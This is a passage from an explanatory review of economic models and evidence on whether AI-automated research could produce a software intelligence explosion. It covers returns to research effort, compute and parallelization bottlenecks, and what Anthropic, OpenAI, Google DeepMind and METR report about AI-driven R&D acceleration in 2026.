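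| Compute for training image-recognition systems | 1/6 | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Improvements in language models that work equally well at any scale | 1/6 | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli needs to know how fast AI is reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. No public record lists all the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. METR's data on how long tasks take people then suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remained for people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of horizon growth to software and gets capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

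This estimate is uncertain, partly because the 60% comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, the share automated by each doubling falls to 30%, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. Replacing the calculation's doubling time of 131 days with METR's later figure of 3.6 months would instead raise the returns to about 4.

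### Why the 49% is not a forecast

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs: the growth rates of efficiency, staff and time horizons, the share of horizon growth due to software, the distribution of task lengths, and σ. In 49% of the draws, both returns were above 1, which counts as an explosion in this model. Only the return for capability was above 1 in 37%, only the return for efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

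Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle. It is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the growth of time horizons more precisely would make almost no difference, even though it is the best-known measure of AI progress.

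The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli explicitly rejects reading it as a one-in-two chance of an explosion. Different reasonable choices would change the percentage. Leaving out the lowest of the four efficiency estimates, for example, would raise the share of draws that pass the efficiency condition from 56% to about 70%. Whatever the subject, about half of the draws will land on each side of a threshold when the central estimate is close to it and the range is wide.

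Any estimate of the probability would also have to account for errors in the model. The model leaves out the need for compute in experiments and training, which could prevent an explosion that the equations predict. It also assumes that people do some tasks at every level of technology, so it can't describe research without people, and it gives no special role to AI that chooses research directions better than any person. Correcting these omissions could change the result in either direction.

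Finally, the count treats a return of 0.99 as a failure and a return of 1.01 as an explosion, although nobody could tell the two apart for years. The median of the lower return across the draws was 0.99. The simulation supports Tadepalli's more modest conclusion that an explosion is plausible, and it shows which measurement would help most.

### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, turn Ho and Whitfill's estimates into a timetable. They average the central values for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that AI does all the research and that no other bottleneck appears. The calculation then has four steps:

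1. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λ−β), which is 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The pace becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, because 1.31^8.5 is about 10. By then software is about 360 times as good.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months.

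After roughly a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

The result depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, and Ho and Whitfill themselves consider a higher value unrealistic. Solomonoff argued that AI researchers might work together this well, but these data come from human researchers.

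The problem arises because steady growth rates determine only r, the ratio of λ to β. If research input grows by 50% a year and efficiency by 70%, λ and β could be 0.7 and 0.5, or 1.4 and 1.0. Ho and Whitfill hope that r is reasonably accurate even though the estimates of λ and β are not. But r determines only whether progress accelerates, and the timetable also depends on the size of λ. The next table holds r at Chan and colleagues' value of 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

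| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 89% | 20 | 37 months |

With a λ of 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden prefer, the same r gives a tenfold acceleration after about three years instead of one and a half. Software would have to become a million times as good by then, so the acceleration is more likely to reach a limit before that point.

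Chan and colleagues' example also starts from the present pace of progress and leaves out the jump that might occur when AI first takes over the research. In Davidson and Houlden's model, this jump matters more than the later acceleration. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They guess that this would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. After that, under their median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. Even so, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates occurs within a single year in 57% of their simulations, and at least ten years of progress does in 18%.

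Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as good within a year.

### What counts as research input

Growth in research input is the denominator of r, and it is hard to measure. Publications are easy to count, but much of the work at AI companies consists of training models and never appears in a paper. Counting researchers overstates the growth in research effort if newcomers are less skilled than the people already in the field, which makes the estimate of r too low.

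Research in one field also helps others. Modern language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and much of the inspiration for these came from work on computer vision. Counting only papers on language would miss that work, but adding all papers on computer vision would include much that has nothing to do with language models. Chan and colleagues note that drawing the boundary too narrowly or too widely does no harm if the work inside and outside it grows at the same rate, but there is little reason to expect that.

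Company data avoid some of these problems but leave out research at universities and other companies, which OpenAI and its rivals also use. University research has probably grown more slowly than the research staff of leading AI companies, so including it would probably lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r. Outside ideas may rarely work at the scale of the largest models, in which case leaving them out matters less.

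Tadepalli lists growth rates for several measures of input. Dividing the same rate of efficiency progress, 0.92, by each gives very different returns.

| Measure of research input | Growth in a year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 1.2 times | 4.4 |
| Staff of leading AI companies | 2.4 times | 1.07 |
| Staff and compute for experiments at a leading company | 3.2 times | 0.8 |

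Tadepalli uses the middle row because the model's feedback loop replaces labour, not experiments. This is reasonable for the model, but anyone who thinks a company's progress depends on the whole sector, or on its experiments, would get a very different answer from the same evidence.

The growth rates also come from different periods. Tadepalli's figure for staff growth covers the years since late 2022, when ChatGPT was released and hiring began to rise rapidly. The figure for the price of running models covers April 2024 to November 2025, and the other three efficiency estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012. If staff numbers grew more slowly in that decade, dividing the decade's efficiency progress by the recent rate of staff growth makes the estimate of r too low.

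The output data have a similar weakness. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. That pace may have changed when reasoning models arrived. Any error in the estimated pace directly affects r, and published estimates of the pace differ by a factor of ten. Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers would now learn more from controlled experiments, such as tests of how much progress comes from better data, than from further analysis of the historical record.

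### Training efficiency and the value of a better model

Most estimates of r use training efficiency, because researchers have better data on it. In the feedback loop, however, AI labour comes from running models, and it is less clear how much labour a developer gains when training takes less compute.

Davidson and Houlden show why r can differ between training and running a model. Suppose a better algorithm achieves the same results with a model half the size. The new model takes half as much computation to run. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply that it also needs only half as much training data, so it takes a quarter as much computation to train. Training efficiency has therefore doubled twice, while running efficiency has doubled once. If all progress were of this kind, an r of 1.4 for training would mean an r of only 0.7 for running. Other improvements help both equally, and Davidson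 and Houlden settle on an r of about 1 for running. They then raise this estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that make a finished model more efficient to run, such as storing its parameters less precisely.

A developer can also use more efficient training to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. To include this in r, Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled whenever an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2, which raised the 1.4 in their calculation to 2.8.

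The same measurement in computer vision can therefore support an r of about 1 or nearly 3, depending on how much a more capable researcher is worth compared with a larger number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues assume for their example that labour grows in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. They add that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, gains in capability would be worth more than the assumption allows. Tadepalli avoids part of the difficulty by treating capability separately, but still assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within each task.

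### Beyond the historical range

All of these values come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Economists developed the underlying equation for whole economies, where research effort and technology grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research labour might grow a thousandfold within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation places no limit on how much work can happen at once, which implies that enough AI researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, some steps have to follow others, and experiments take time to run.

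The estimates also need to be adjusted for past growth in computing power, which will not continue in a loop with fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues expect this growth to make the historical values of r too high, while leaving out gains made after pretraining makes them too low.

Finally, r must fall as software approaches the limit of what fixed hardware allows. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. They put the limit at between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements in training efficiency beyond the first AI that can do all the research. They estimate that a human brain does about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning and that training such an AI might take 10^28, which would leave room for four tenfold improvements before AI learned as efficiently as a person. They acknowledge that their estimate of the room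 for improvement beyond that point is largely guesswork.

With their median values, r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 tenfold improvements away. r falls to 1 after a sixth of that distance, when training has become about 70 times as efficient, and progress slows from there. If r fell in the same way from Chan and colleagues' 1.39, it would be about 1.06 after the 8.5 doublings in their example, so the tenfold acceleration would take longer than 17 months or might not happen at all. Davidson and Houlden stress that r could fall much more steeply, or hardly fall until software was close to its limit. Forethought adds that the sooner AI can do all the research, the more easy improvements will be left for it to find.

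## Whether limited hardware would stop the loop

Most estimates of r treat researchers as the only input to AI research. But researchers also need compute to run experiments. In a software loop, the number of AI researchers grows while the stock of chips stays the same, so each researcher has less and less hardware for testing ideas.

Research labor could grow far more than the hardware available for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. If an expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's systems, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million with the same hardware for experiments, the experimental compute per researcher would fall to one ten-thousandth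 of its previous level.

Experiments already use most of the compute in AI research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, and that the rest went to experiments and other training.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the objection before arguing against it. According to the objection, AI researchers could design experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early, but once they had removed all the waste, the pace of progress would depend on how many experiments the hardware could run. Progress would then slow, because as ideas get harder to find, each advance would take more experiments than the one before.

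### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for research and L is cognitive labour, each set to 1 at its present level. α is the weight of compute, and ρ measures how well the two inputs substitute for each other. If ρ is above 0, Y can grow without limit as labour grows, even with fixed compute. If ρ is below 0, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y can never exceed α^(1/ρ) while compute stays at 1.

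Forethought gives the two inputs equal weight, so α is 0.5. With a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, K^α L^(1−α), which has no ceiling, but ten times the labour makes progress only 3.2 times as fast.

Many papers replace ρ with the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ = 1/(1−ρ). In Tadepalli's model, σ instead measures substitution between tasks. Compute and labour are substitutes when their σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table shows how fast progress becomes when compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weights.

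| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimates of ρ from studies of other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. Epoch AI took a σ of 0.7, close to the value in the fourth row, from a study of American manufacturing. It concluded that a software explosion would die out before efficiency improved tenfold.

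The ceiling is very sensitive to the weight α, which Forethought treats as a detail. When ρ is −0.2, raising compute's weight from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for the loop in the long run. In the notation of Jones's law, a software explosion requires the following:

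- **σ above 1:** r must be above 1, as in the models without compute.
- **σ equal to 1:** r multiplied by the weight of labour must be above 1.
- **σ below 1:** β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible. If it held, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

### What the spending of four companies shows

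Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. The method relies on prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee. If compute and labour are good substitutes, the ratio will change a lot. In symbols, with H for staff, w for wages and c for the price of compute:

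log(K/H) = σ log(w/c) + constant

In the baseline version, K is the amount of research compute, and σ is estimated at 2.58. This means that each time compute halved in price relative to wages, companies used about six times as much of it per employee. On this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and limited hardware would not necessarily stop the loop.

The alternative version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Compute became much cheaper over the decade, but training runs grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers can't do without these experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero,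 extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Adding the size of training runs to the equation changed σ completely. This counts against the baseline model, because σ should not have changed if that model were right.

The alternative version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if it changed over time. The assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which Whitfill and Wu admit could make the estimate badly wrong. And it puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the model's close fit (it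 explains 98% of the variation) is little evidence in its favour.

The baseline result is also fragile. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives a σ of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which doesn't rule out a value below 1. Calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10, which would make the inputs complements, but only just. At that value, and with equal weights on the inputs, the ceiling would be about 325 times the present pace, so the bottleneck would hardly matter for a long time.

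Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe these findings as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues similarly call the evidence on compute mixed.

### A correction by a factor of three

Limited compute can block an explosion even without a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill used publications to estimate r at between about 1.2 and 1.9. They also made an estimate from OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. They guessed that compute makes up 59% to 75% of research spending, with a central value of two thirds. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so one percent more compute should raise research input by about two thirds of a percent.

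Research input grew at a continuous rate of 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15, and efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.1, so r is 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96.

This r applies when compute and labour grow together. In a software loop only labour grows, and at a weight of one third, doubling it raises research input by 26% instead of 100%. The return for the loop is therefore r divided by three, or 0.32. The same correction reduces the estimates from publications to 0.63 for language models and about 0.4 for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Across all three ranges, only the upper end for language models, 1.07, stays above the threshold.

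Davidson and Houlden allowed for the same problem, but this lowered their r only from 4 to 3. Faster software progress would raise OpenAI's r slightly. The personal best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's r would be 2.0 before the correction and 0.67 after it.

The factor of three depends on the Cobb–Douglas form, in which the weights never change. If σ is above 1, the weight of labour rises as labour becomes abundant, and the correction gradually disappears. If σ is below 1, the weight of labour falls and the correction keeps growing. For example, if labour's weight is 50% today and ρ is −0.2, it falls to 20% once there is a thousand times as much labour. A share of spending in the 2020s, when nearly all the labour was human and expensive, may therefore be a poor guide to research with millions of cheap AI workers.

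### Cheaper experiments and smaller ones

Forethought's main reply is that the real input to research is experiments, not compute, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow with the level of technology, so neither becomes a bottleneck. Under this assumption, the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1, and the factor-of-three correction no longer applies.

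A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative about the next model. Better algorithms don't let a company with fixed hardware run more of these experiments. The company will use its more efficient methods in the largest run too, so an experiment at one percent of that run's scale will take as much compute as before.

Forethought has two responses. The first is that if near-frontier experiments were essential, software progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of these experiments that the world could run fell considerably, yet there is no sign that software progress slowed. This is good evidence against strict complements, provided that the measured progress came from research and not from the growing training runs themselves.

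The other response is that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a factor x. If experiments at a thousandth of the full scale are reliable, x is 1,000, and a company can run a thousand times as many informative experiments. But a fixed x only changes the starting point. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to find ways to learn from ever smaller experiments. Researchers have predicted pretraining loss for runs with up to a thousand times as much compute, but they have predicted language models' scores after reinforcement learning only for runs with two or three times as much.

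Forethought also doubts that values of ρ from other industries apply to AI:

- The studies behind them typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital. An intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- Studies over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks. Charles Jones has suggested that people need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs, and fast-thinking AIs might need only days or weeks.
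- The studies measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.
- Companies can improve AI in several ways, for example through better data or better scaffolding, and can concentrate on whichever needs the least compute.

From these points and conversations with AI researchers, Forethought concludes that a ceiling below ten times the present pace is implausible and that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. This partly assumes the answer, since the two sides disagree about how high the ceiling is. Forethought adds that the choice of ρ within this range matters little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But the table above shows a threefold difference when labour has grown a thousandfold, which is not negligible,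 and a sixteenfold difference when it has grown 100,000-fold.

Forethought offers several replies to the argument that limited hardware would stop the loop, but it gives only a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

All of these estimates assume that past software progress would have been possible without growing hardware. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also divided up the total efficiency gain since the LSTM.

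According to Epoch AI, most of the progress came from the transformer and from the finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that developers should increase data as fast as model size. Both help more at larger scales. The other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues studied helped about equally at every scale but contributed very little. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest.

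This would make hardware more valuable than it looks. Researchers usually assume that effective compute, C, equals software efficiency times training compute, C = A × T, and calculate A by dividing C by T. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this version, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Suppose T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100. Effective compute rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, effective compute stays at 10,000 until the company gets more chips. If T also grows tenfold, effective compute rises to 1,000,000.

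In this example, ten times the chips bring a hundred times the effective compute, so returns to hardware are superlinear, with an elasticity of 2. The usual calculation would count one of those two orders of magnitude as software progress, so the usual estimates of r would be too high for a loop with fixed hardware. Using Tadepalli's figure for improvements that work equally well at any scale gave returns of only 0.10.

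It would also weaken Forethought's argument about near-frontier experiments. Software progress seemed steady as those experiments became scarcer, but that may be because larger training runs were producing gains from older ideas.

These findings should be treated with caution because the two changes that matter most were one-offs and the figures for large models are mostly extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data or post-training, which may explain much of the progress since then. Epoch AI accepts that scale matters but isn't convinced that it explains all the numbers.

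Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because companies kept building larger clusters. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that would help only on hardware they couldn't afford, or to perfect methods for hardware that would soon be obsolete. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would presumably look for improvements that work at the existing scale. No one knows how many such improvements exist.

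### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of compute, research may not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. The usual models account for duplicated work by setting λ below 1, but Ho and Whitfill pointed out that these models don't limit how much research can happen at once. Trammell (2026) adds such a limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

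Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. However many engineers work on it, they can't double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, build them, test them and start again. Better tools can shorten this process. An accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, would let engineers test many changes at once. But at any moment, the available tools limit how many engineers can do useful work.

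Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology. The effective amount of research is then whichever is smaller, the number of researchers or the number that current tools can keep usefully busy. AI research has two such limits:

- **Experiments take time.** More chips allow more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten the serial steps within each one. Nor can a company try everything at once. If each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, storing every possible version would take a structure too large for light to cross within the age of the universe.
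- **Researchers have to coordinate.** A million AI researchers need a million different useful things to do, and they have to learn from one another's results.

AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can read one another's logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain but not to remove the limit. Identical copies share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

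The effect on the loop depends on how fast the limit rises. Suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^π, where A is the level of technology. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the loop exponent is then 0.5 + 0.8π.

| π | Loop exponent p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.3 | The limit never binds, and the explosion is as fast as in the usual model |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
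| 0.625 | 1 | Growth stays exponential |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | Growth slows down |

The first three rows correspond to the cases Trammell distinguishes. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so we can learn little about π from the historical record. In one possible experiment, researchers would give progressively larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time, and record when additional agents start repeating one another's work.

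### When the hardware grows too

Growth in the stock of chips could keep software progress from fading. Suppose that r is 1, compute has two thirds of the weight, and AI does all the research. If hardware stays fixed, software progress fades. But the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and more chips allow both more experiments and more AI researchers. Under these assumptions, software efficiency would eventually grow about sixfold a year, compared with roughly threefold in Ho and Whitfill's data. Progress would be faster but would not explode, and it would continue at that pace only as long as the stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year.

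An explosion requires AI to speed up the growth of hardware as well. Davidson and colleagues model the links between fields of research and the economy, and among the fields themselves. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough.

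Cunningham and colleagues express a similar condition as a sum, with the following parts:

1. the software loop, in which better AI improves algorithms
2. the loop in which better AI raises income, which pays for training compute and data
3. the loop in which the same income pays for experiments and for running AI researchers

An explosion requires the sum to be above 1, so loops that would each fade alone can accelerate together, as in the earlier example with software and chips. The income can be the whole economy's or one company's. AI companies already buy more chips as their products improve, though investors still provide much of the money.

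These loops are much slower than the one through software. A company can put a better AI system to work on research almost as soon as it exists, but better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, as Chan and colleagues note. Forethought's forecast of a possible 100,000-fold gain covers a single year. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours expects the loops outside algorithms to take five to 20 years to transform society, rather than a few months.

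Construction also needs land, electricity and permission. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. One developer can avoid some of the wait by buying a larger share of the chips that existing factories make, but developers can't all do this at once.

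## What AI companies report about acceleration so far

If the software loop is already speeding up, the first signs should appear inside the companies that build the leading models. Since June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on how they use AI in their own research and development (R&D). Most of these figures measure how much work AI does, but the growth equations depend on how fast AI improves.

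### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, that share was a few percent. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

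In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a measure of how independently Claude works. Claude "leads" work when it completes it with only high-level human supervision. The share of the company's R&D work that Claude leads rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. Campbell (2026) also reports the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

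OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI also estimates its agents do three days' work for every day of work its human researchers do. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

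Even when AI does a large share of the work, the part it doesn't do limits the speed-up. If AI made 80% of the work instant, the remaining 20% would take as long as before, so by Amdahl's law the whole could go at most five times as fast. If AI made 26% instant, the limit would be 1.35 times. Coding is also only part of research. If coding took 40% of a researcher's time and AI made four fifths of it instant, the researcher would work about 1.5 times as fast.

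The share of code written by AI can also rise because people produce code they would not have bothered to write before. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that engineers could be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because much of the extra code has very little value. Code also still needs checking, and Anthropic found that human review became a new bottleneck as the amount of code grew.

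Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts instead from the eightfold rise in code per engineer and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. A simple version of this reasoning uses the Cobb–Douglas formula. If coding has a third of the weight in research, eight times the code doubles the output, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

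Some of Anthropic's own tests indicate which parts of research have become faster. In one, the company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so these results don't carry over to real training runs, but the comparison between models is fair.

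Claude has improved less at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions, chosen because the researcher was about to go down an unhelpful path, and had several models propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, shown how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

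### Surveys and controlled studies

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

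METR's distrust of such answers comes partly from its own experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

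In February 2026, METR published results from a larger follow-up study. Developers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both groups included no effect. Many developers also left out of the experiment tasks they were no longer willing to do without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the results understate the gain. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

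These experiments are the best evidence against taking staff estimates at face value, but they tested older models on ordinary software projects, so they are weak evidence about AI companies in late 2026. A similar trial would be harder to run now, because researchers who delegate whole projects to agents have no comparable way of working without them.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

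A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said a major factor in its recent gains was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors. The News International reported the remark under the headline *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the October report is about the rate of progress and Kavukcuoglu's remark is about its causes. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep its index rising steadily, and AI could be supplying much of that effort. Releases can also come faster without the index rising faster, if each one is a smaller step. Some of the "recent gains" may also have come after the October report. The statements do conflict if those gains include Argon's score, which the company had explained without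 mentioning AI's contribution to research.

Chan and colleagues note that Google told METR earlier in the year that it used AI in almost all work involving code, technical design and research ideas. Yet Google's capability index shows no acceleration, so its figures are a useful check on the other companies' counts.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies choose which of their figures to publish, and some researchers suspect commercial motives. After Anthropic's June report, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted in Scientific American, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". The main outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

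Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

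The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

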